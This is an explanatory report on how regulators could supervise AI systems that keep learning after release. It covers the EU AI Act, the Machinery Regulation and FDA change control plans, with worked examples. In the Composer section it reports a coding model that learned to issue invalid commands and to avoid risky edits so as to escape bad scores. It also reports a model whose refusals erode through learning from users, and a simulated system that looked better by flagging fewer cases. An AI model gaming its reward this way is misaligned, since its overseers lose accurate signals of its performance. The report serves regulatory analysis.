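# Regulating and supervising self-learning AI: what a strict regime would require

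## What self-learning AI is and what regulating it involves

Self-learning AI is artificial intelligence that changes its own behaviour or capability through learning that no person directs step by step. The term covers two different kinds of system: those that keep learning after release, and those that do the research and engineering that produces their own successors. Neither fits well with the usual way of regulating a product, which is to examine it, approve it and then rely on it staying the same.

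### Training, weights, release and use

A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the example of a spam filter. People label a large number of e-mails as spam or not spam, and the developer runs them through the system, which adjusts itself until it has learned the patterns that distinguish the two. It can then sort e-mails that nobody has labelled. Some systems learn without labels. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and a robot arm can learn to grasp objects through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score, the reward, to mark success.

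All this adjusting is called training. It produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which store what the model has learned and determine its output. The weights normally stay fixed after release, when the developer lets customers or the public use the model. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that a released model works with whatever fits into its "context window", the limited amount of text it can process in one session, and ordinarily retains none of it once the session ends.

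Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2026, describes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it, and then deploy it. Safety testing depends on the freezing. When a government institute tests whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, the result is useful because the public will get the same weights that the testers had. The result remains valid until the developer releases a new version, when the testers can repeat the evaluation.

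### Three things called self-learning

In its weakest sense, "self-learning" describes ordinary machine learning. A spam filter, for example, might learn its rules from data instead of having programmers write them, but finish learning before any customer installs it. A statute using this definition would cover most of what companies sell as AI.

In continual learning, a system keeps learning after release by changing its weights or some other lasting state while in use. The EU's AI Act refers to this kind of learning when it defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that adaptiveness "refers to self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use" (quoted from the *Recital 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission explains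 that, after adapting, a system may give a different result for the same input.

Because the definition uses the word "may", the Commission reads it as covering systems whether or not they learn after release. The definition therefore does not distinguish frozen models from changing ones. Any special treatment has to come from elsewhere in the Act, chiefly from its rules on "substantial modification", an unplanned change big enough to need a fresh assessment. The recital also lacks the full force of law. Recitals do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's 2026 amendments, points out, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

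AI can also help to build its successor. When AI systems carry out AI research and engineering, with any degree of human direction, this is usually called automated AI research. It becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI) when an AI system proposes, carries out, tests and adopts improvements to itself or its successor, and the improved system repeats the process. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that, on some estimates, AI could be training more powerful successors autonomously by the summer of 2027. This can happen inside a company well before a release, so a rule that takes effect only when a product goes on sale would apply too late.

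Many real systems fall near the borders. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, offers a practical way to sort them by what the learning changes and how long the change lasts.

A model may learn only within one conversation. If a user corrects it, it does better later in that conversation because the correction stays in its context window. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as the lowest level of continual learning. It can matter, since long conversations already weaken the safeguards of some models. But the next user gets the original system, so for most legal purposes it belongs with the frozen models.

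A chatbot with memory is harder to classify. It writes notes about a user to a store outside the model and reads them back in later sessions, so its behaviour changes lastingly but its weights do not. Barez would exclude it from continual learning, with good reason, because anyone can delete a harmful note but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues include it, one level above the single conversation. The wider definition seems safer for a regulator, though Barez's point is a reason to regulate stored notes less strictly. Experiments in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also support the wider definition. They compared several ways of keeping a language model up to date and found that some kinds of adaptation had to go into the weights, while others worked through material kept outside the model. A rule about weights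 alone would miss that outside material and give developers a reason to put more there.

A recommender that a video service retrains every night on the day's clicks has new weights each morning. Such retraining is not unusual, and *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, an O'Reilly textbook chapter, describes how often to retrain as the question almost every machine-learning engineer asks. The recommender counts as a continual learner if the software gathers the clicks, retrains and deploys the new version without a human decision. It is then learning in use, even though it does so in a nightly batch. If engineers review each new version and choose to release it, this is ordinary machine learning done often. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw a similar line, excluding new versions that a provider releases because these lack "continuous and autonomous adaptation".

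An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, may also rewrite those tools. Saving a new script in a folder for later use is much like what the chatbot does with its notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues place an agent's changes to its own architecture at their highest level, alongside changes to the weights. An agent that tests its changes, keeps the ones that work and sets the improved version to do the same again is a small case of recursive self-improvement, even if no one thought of it as research.

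### Which systems learn after release

Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The clearest exception at the time was a narrow model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit in Cursor's AI code editor and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained that Cursor retrains Tab on whether users accept or reject its suggestions, releasing a new version and collecting fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

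Their simplified version of the reward shows how a model can learn without step-by-step direction. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It scores an accepted suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25 and silence at 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 25%. People chose the three scores, but nobody told the model which suggestions to drop. The retrained Tab still made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate.

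Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs automated tests for regressions and, if the results are good, releases the new version. They report modest gains. The share of the agent's edits that stay in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

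They also report two failures. The training process at first discarded examples in which Composer gave a tool an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff noticed both problems and changed the reward. The harm was slight in a coding assistant, but both times a live product had learned a habit that its makers did not want.

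Each version of Composer is still frozen and could be tested, but it lasts only a few hours. The company's own automated checks can keep up with that pace, but an outside examiner who needs several weeks can't.

Narrow industrial systems are also starting to learn after release. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from MVTec Software that lets image-recognition models adapt to changing production conditions. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. A factory like this cannot store all its old sensor data, and a model trained only on new data gets worse on older machines. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Such results are an argument against a blanket ban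 on learning after release.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), however, describes providers updating the big general-purpose models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed weight changes after release as "under research", while in-conversation learning and memory features were in wide use. So the change since Wilf-Townsend wrote has been mostly in specialised products. Composer comes closest to being a counterexample, but it is a coding model.

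The main technical obstacle is that new training abruptly overwrites what a network already stores. Researchers named this "catastrophic forgetting" more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Barez adds that a model can also lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else. He imagines a coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. People who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the model learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. There is also a commercial obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release, because test reports and outside sign-offs all refer to one particular set of weights.

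Opinions differ on how long these obstacles will last. Barez thought in January 2026 that continual learning at the frontier was "pretty far by AI timelines". The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that it may be closer than most people assume.

### The regulator's tools

A government that wants to control either form of self-learning has five main tools, which build on one another.

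A strict regime needs a definition, so that people know what the law covers. A clear one is hard to write. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticises the Commission's attempt to explain the AI Act's basic term for leaving this unclear. The developer must also get permission before starting the activity or selling the product. Supervision then means continuing oversight by a body with legal power to inspect, demand information and order changes. A stop order lets the authority halt the activity. California's proposals of November 2026, reported by Hashim and colleagues, include versions of both, with independent monitors for AI labs and emergency shutdowns. Finally, the regime needs penalties. Under the AI Act, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according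 to VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*.

A strict regime uses all five parts: binding rules, permission before the activity starts, supervision while it runs, the power to stop it, and punishment for anyone who goes ahead without permission. Plenty of regulation has only some of these. If an authority licenses a self-learning system but doesn't supervise it, the system may have changed a week later, leaving the authority with outdated information. An authority that supervises the system but has no power to stop it can only report what it finds.

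### An early account of the difficulty

Much of the difficulty of regulating AI was apparent a decade ago, when Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked why AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, industrial pollution or mass-produced goods. Those needed big, expensive sites, so regulators could easily find out who was creating a risk and where. Scherer thought AI development differed in four ways. It is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because the people working on one component may be far apart. It is discrete, meaning made up of separate parts, because different groups can build the components at different times without coordinating. And it is opaque, because outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library to which users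 had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes, and some of them did not indicate where they lived.

Scherer also saw that learning makes this worse, because what a "learning AI" does depends partly on its experiences after it leaves the designer, and no designer can predict those. Yet Scherer's proposed remedy was milder than a strict regime. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe, but a company could sell an uncertified one if it accepted strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system causes, regardless of fault. Makers of certified systems would pay only if they had been negligent. Scherer wrote that a stricter alternative, compulsory approval modeled on American drug regulation, might be necessary "if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk".

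The scheme still assumes that a certified product stays fixed. Sellers could not modify a certified system, and after an accident a court would determine when the system had departed from its certified version. A model like Composer could do so within five hours of certification, and its maker would have made the change.

Some of Scherer's four features have held up better than others. Discreetness fits small projects better than the most capable models. The AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on AI, both have provisions that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, which makes sense only if the training that matters is very large. Scherer, too, took some comfort from the growing role of big corporations. But continual learning could bring diffuseness back. Wilf-Townsend points out that if models change with use, control over them passes from a few expert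 companies to many inexpert users, and there could be at least as many models as users. The computation a developer used before release would then be a much weaker guide to what any one model can do.

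## When a changed system counts as a new one: the European rules

When a self-learning system changes after an authority has approved it, someone has to decide whether the approval still covers it. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) connects this to the philosophical puzzle of when a thing that changes is still the same thing, and gives the example of a hospital emergency department that uses an AI system to sort incoming patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease brings in patients who differ from those in the training data. The supplier retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the supplier does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the supplier insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think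 it is a different one and want a full, costly reassessment. The answer matters beyond this hospital because the supplier has sold licences to twelve institutions in the country.

The EU's AI Act specifies when a changed system counts as a new one, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products already covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, border control and credit scoring (Annex III). A coding assistant like Composer would normally be neither, so these rules would not apply to it however often it retrained. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, some of which depend on how much computation was used in training.

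### The test for a substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must complete a conformity assessment. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone systems, no authority takes part. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need an outside assessor. A company that sells a credit-scoring system therefore certifies the system itself, and later makes the first decision about whether a change has made it a new system.

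Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then carry out a new assessment, even if it sells no more copies and an existing customer keeps using the system. Under Recital 128, the law should treat the modified system as a new AI system. Examples include a change of operating system or software architecture.

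The recital is slightly stricter than Article 3(23), because it covers a change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the article requires an actual effect. The difference matters for a system that has just retrained itself, because nobody knows whether the new weights comply until someone tests them. The article prevails, but a cautious provider would test the system before deciding whether it counts as new.

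Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. American regulators do something similar for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. The European exception covers changes to the system "and its performance". A provider who writes only that the model will retrain every week has described a change to the system but not to its performance. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) likewise read the exception as covering retraining for which the provider has defined both the allowed updates and the expected shifts in performance.

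### What the provider must do while the system learns

Even if every change is exempt, other duties continue. Under Article 15, providers must design learning systems to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its system wrongly refuses a group of applicants, the lender will have no repayment records that reveal the mistake, and each retraining may reinforce it.

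Checking for such bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, which EU law tightly restricts. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A system that refuses loans on its own needs more oversight than one that sorts applications for a clerk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

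Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. Article 12 requires the system's logs to help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. This suggests that a system can become a new one through use, without an engineer deliberately altering it, since there would otherwise be little reason to search the logs.

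### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development, so providers do not yet have official accuracy or robustness standards for judging a change.

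| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products; deadline for adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |
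| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the systems are older |

The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification, the exception for planned learning, or Articles 14 and 15, but it clarified the rule for systems already on sale. Apart from systems for public authorities, an older high-risk system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under recital 39, units of the same type and model may stay on sale without further certification as long as the design remains unchanged.

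It is unclear how this applies to a system that retrains itself. New weights are arguably not a new design, in which case a scoring system that went on sale in November 2027 could keep learning for years outside the high-risk rules. However, Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which suggests that retraining could bring the system under those rules. That test would be hard to apply, because the older system never had an initial conformity assessment under the Act and so has no approved plan or documented starting point to compare it with.

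### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is more direct. It has one category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and another for machines with such systems built in. A manufacturer cannot certify these itself, even if it follows every harmonised standard. It must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government, which can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit.

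The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and its readers disagree about whether the category includes models whose weights were fixed before sale. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift truck whose AI detects an imminent collision and brakes. Suppose the manufacturer trained the detection model on images of warehouses and then fixed its weights. On the narrow reading, the category excludes the truck because nothing in it evolves. On the broad reading, the category applies because the model's behaviour evolved from data during training, and the model is just as opaque to an inspector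 as one that keeps learning.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning" if it covered every trained model. But a frozen model can also fail to recognise a person who steps out from behind a stack of boxes, so the broad reading fits the purpose better.

The answer can determine whether the braking system is high-risk, because under Article 6(1) of the AI Act a safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to needs a third-party assessment. If the frozen braking system falls outside the self-evolving category, and nothing else about the truck requires an outside assessor, the manufacturer can certify the truck without one. The AI requirements that the Commission is to add to the Machinery Regulation would not apply to the braking system either, because they will cover only systems that are high-risk under Article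 6(1).

Those requirements also come from the Omnibus. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani call the interval a "two-year limbo" and object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their stronger point is that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will contain. The delay alone is a weak complaint, since AI in lifts and medical devices has the same date and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

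### A credit-scoring system that updates every week

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. Suppose a company launches such a system in January 2028 and retrains it every Sunday on the latest repayment records. At launch, when the system compares a borrower who repaid with one who defaulted, it ranks the one who repaid as the safer borrower 78% of the time. Its approval rate is 4 percentage points lower for applicants under 30 than for older applicants.

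The company describes the weekly update in its technical documentation. Only the weights change, while the data fields and the type of model stay the same. Ranking accuracy must stay above 75% and the age gap below 6 points, or the previous version remains in use. To counter the feedback loop, the lender approves a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and checks whether they repay. Its staff can overrule any score and suspend the system.

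In March interest rates rise and more borrowers default. The retrained model gives more weight to existing debts, so some people who would have got a loan in February are now refused. Accuracy is 77% and the age gap is 4.5 points. The company foresaw this kind of change and its effect is within the stated limits, so Article 43(4) exempts the update. The company records the update and carries on monitoring.

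In June the company adds mobile-phone payment records. Accuracy rises to 80%, but the age gap widens to 9 points. The plan did not mention new data, and the change affects compliance with the Act's rules on data and bias. It is therefore a substantial modification, even though the system has improved on the measure the lender cares about most. The company needs a new conformity assessment before it can use the new version.

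The case would be harder if nobody added any data, but the model gradually came to mark down people who apply at night through weekly retraining. Night-shift workers would get fewer loans, while accuracy and the age gap stayed within their limits. The company foresaw the retraining but not this effect. Article 43(4), read literally, would not exempt the change, because the company never described it. In practice, the company might not notice the change, because its plan contains no measure that would reveal it.

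In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) tested how much a fixed check on each update can achieve, using a simulation of a credit pipeline that screens customers for compliance risks. When the screening rule changed, the software proposed changes to its own instructions and checks, while any model's weights were to stay fixed. The fixed check admitted a change only if it significantly reduced the relevant errors and broke no more than 0.5% of the answers that the current version got right. It admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of the 144 increased errors on cases that the fixed check had not used.

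Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler rule, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Under this rule, the same process admitted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so missed cases were harder to see than false alarms. The system could therefore appear to improve by flagging fewer cases. A provider that tracks only the mistakes customers or staff happen to notice could make the same error.

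The experiment used synthetic data and no language model, and the correct repair was always available for the software to find. It is therefore evidence that a strict gate can reject bad changes, but it shows little about whether a real agent would propose good ones. Akhtyamov also points out that the gate offers no protection if the supplier of a hosted model changes that model. The lender's decisions might then change even though its own software had not.

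### What the 2026 papers find missing

One gap Ferrario identifies is that the Act calls for high levels of trustworthiness but does not specify how to combine accuracy, fairness, security and other properties into an overall level, or how far that level may fall. Ferrario also doubts that the exception for planned changes is enough, because the idea that a provider could anticipate every permissible change is "practically untenable". This is especially true of generative systems, whose intended purpose is often vague.

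Ferrario's remedy is a composite score divided into a few broad levels. A drop to a lower level would prompt a reassessment, but small movements within a level would not, so trivial updates would not trigger paperwork. Ferrario would also tolerate a temporary decline in one quality if the others stayed high. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose requirements apply separately. For example, a lender cannot make up for unequal treatment of applicants with better cybersecurity.

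Ferrario's main criticism is that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same one, and largely leaves the question to laws on particular products. The problem can arise even with frozen software, for example when resellers offer near-identical systems under different names, but learning makes it harder. If the twelve hospitals' copies each learn from their own patients, an accident at one hospital may reveal a fault that all twelve copies share, or one that only that hospital's copy has acquired. The Act gives authorities no criterion for deciding how far evidence about one copy applies to the others.

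An updated system can also mislead its users even if it legally counts as the same system. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where the same input produces a different output after an update and even expert users cannot tell why. They imagine a system that advises whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The provider retrains it after a firmware upgrade to the hospital's scanners. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often than before.

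The change stays within the approved limits, so nobody has to repeat the assessment. Four days later, a doctor who does not know about the change relies on the system's advice and a patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system complied and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. This weakens the human oversight that Article 14 requires, because a person must know how a system currently behaves to oversee it properly. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a short notice on the screen where doctors make the decision, with fuller records for auditors. They reject announcing every update, since users would soon ignore the notices.

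For AI agents, the first difficulty is detecting that a change has occurred. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the Act together with draft standards and related EU laws, and concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion is severe but reasonable, because a provider that cannot establish what changed cannot show that it planned the change or that the agent still complies.

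Nannini and colleagues also count accumulated memory and learning within a conversation as forms of the "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of AI. The substantial-modification test applies to the whole system, so an agent could in principle count as a new system because its stored notes had changed, even if its weights had not. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, had issued no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes during use. The Omnibus has since created separate codes for assessors qualified to examine agentic AI and systems that learn from their environment, but the codes contain no method for measuring such a system's drift.

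### Can small permitted changes add up to a different system?

A provider could follow its plan every week and still end up with a system that nobody would have approved at the start. Whether the rules prevent this depends largely on what each new version has to match.

The lender's age gap was 4 points at launch. If it grows by 0.3 points with each weekly update, every update passes under a plan that allows a change of up to 1 point from the previous version, and after a year the gap is 19.6 points. If the plan measures the change from the launch version instead, the fourth update fails, because the gap has grown by 1.2 points. Under the fixed ceiling of 6 points in the example above, the update in week seven would fail.

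The objection therefore defeats a plan that compares each version only with the last. Akhtyamov's gate has this weakness because each update may break up to 0.5% of the answers that the current version gets right. In the worst case, 52 updates could break about a quarter of them, even though each update must also fix other errors. The simulation cannot show how likely this is, because the gate admitted fewer than two changes per run on average.

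The Act itself is less exposed to this problem because Article 3(23) refers back to the initial assessment, and Article 72 requires the provider to check compliance with the requirements regardless of how the previous version performed. But many of those requirements contain no numbers. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a figure or a defined starting state, a provider can describe almost any gradual decline as normal variation, and some will have a commercial reason to do so.

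Ferrario and Hatherley propose a way to measure the accumulated change. The provider records a set of measurements at launch, **m**(*t*₀), and repeats them after each update, giving **m**(*tᵢ*). It then calculates the distance between the two sets, in the simplest version by adding up the absolute differences. If the distance exceeds a threshold *ε*, the provider must tell users about the update. Adding the differences also catches small changes in accuracy, false alarms and the age gap that each stay within their own limits. The method still misses anything the provider did not measure, such as the treatment of night-time applicants.

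Comparing a system with its launch version can also be too rigid. After a recession, a lender should not have to keep judging applicants as it did in a boom. In one of Akhtyamov's tests, the gate kept applying the old screening rule after the rule had changed, and rejected every proposal, including the correct repairs. A provider could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the launch version, running both versions on the same recent cases, and scoring their answers by the current rules. The Act does not expressly require providers to keep the launch version for this purpose. Crossing Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold leads only to a notice, but a regulator could set a second, higher threshold that required a new conformity assessment. The newly assessed version would then become the baseline.

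## Freezing a system or approving its changes in advance

A regulator has three ways to deal with a product that learns. It can lock the product, so that customers get the version the regulator examined and any significant change needs a new application. It can approve an envelope, a list of future changes and the tests each one must pass, and let the manufacturer make those changes without applying again. Or it can let the product learn freely and monitor its performance. The most developed rules are in medicine. American regulators began by locking medical software, now also approve envelopes, and are asking how much they could leave to monitoring.

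A locked model goes out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change. A model that learns continuously can keep up but, according to *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), may also develop unexpected behaviour. Engineers describe this as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and stability, the ability to retain what the model has already learned. An intermediate design learns in separate steps, each producing a new version, instead of updating itself with every case. Approving a range of changes in advance suits this design best because the manufacturer can test a fixed version before each release.

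### From locked software to change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs another 510(k). A company that wanted to retrain its model every month might therefore have to submit a new application each time.

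In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this in a discussion paper, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer would describe future changes in its original application, and the FDA would review them together with the device. The agency authorised the first plans as early as 2020, without waiting for new legislation, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

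Congress gave advance approval of changes an express legal basis in December 2022. *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the new section of the U.S. Code, removes the need for a further application when a change is consistent with an approved plan. It covers all devices, with or without AI. The FDA may require labelling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and a minimum level of performance for each change.

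The FDA followed with detailed guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan. Other countries may do the same. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

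### What a plan contains and what it leaves out

Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart tracing, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. Staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often, so the manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

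The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a manufacturer's plan have three parts. The description of modifications specifies the retraining, the performance it should achieve, whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and deliver the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

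The impact assessment partly solves the problem of small permitted changes adding up to a different system. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that the assessment should compare each modified version with the device as it was before any modification. A competitor who claims equivalence must likewise compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, unless the agency has since cleared the updated one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's exception for planned changes, Article 43(4) of the AI Act, does not specify how detailed a plan must be.

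The FDA staff described three kinds of change that are generally suitable for approval in advance. A manufacturer can retrain a model on new data of the same type to improve its measured performance. It can also allow the device to take input from new sources, such as another company's scanner, or adapt the device to a particular group within the patient population that the FDA originally approved. In every case the device must keep its intended use, and the staff advised manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test.

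Any change outside the plan follows the ordinary rules. The webinar gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its manufacturer retrains the model, and the software processes images 20% faster without losing accuracy. The plan allowed this, so the manufacturer records the change and releases it. The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the drug. This change needs a new application because it could significantly affect safety and was not in the plan. A change that was in the plan but fails its tests will usually need one too.

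The plan is also enforceable, unlike the guidance. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal categories that let the agency go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

### Two updates to an eye-screening model

Suppose a company sells a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The plan allows retraining on new photographs from the same cameras, as long as each version stays above three minimum scores. One of these applies only to people with cataracts, whose photographs are hazier. The test set includes 1,000 people with the disease, 100 of whom also have cataracts.

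| Measure | Floor | Original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, everyone | 90% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Specificity, everyone | 85% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| Sensitivity, people with cataracts | 85% | 88% | 89% | 80% |

Update A is inside the envelope, so the company can release it. Update B finds 953 of the 1,000 people with the disease, compared with 916 for the original. But it misses 20 of the 100 who also have cataracts, where the original missed 12, and the overall improvement hides that loss. The company cannot release update B under the plan. It could reasonably argue for release because the update finds 37 more people overall, but it would have to make that argument to the FDA in a new application.

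Even the cataract floor gives less protection than it seems to, because 100 people is a small sample. Update A's score of 89% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so its true sensitivity in this group could be below 85%. If the plan required 95% confidence that sensitivity was at least 85%, update A would fail as well. The company would need to test about 240 people with both conditions to pass with the same score. If a plan sets floors for subgroups but no sample sizes, an update whose true sensitivity is below a floor could still pass by chance.

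A real update, to a system called Fibresolve, followed a similar pattern. Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its makers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used in training. The makers also had to check that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups. Small losses in a subgroup could still accumulate over several updates, because this check used only the previous version, whereas the original targets limited losses in the overall figures.

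### Few devices have plans, and most are locked

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but few of them have a change plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Companies with differing levels of experience had obtained them, so the process does not seem to shut out newcomers. The researchers could not identify why other companies had not obtained plans.

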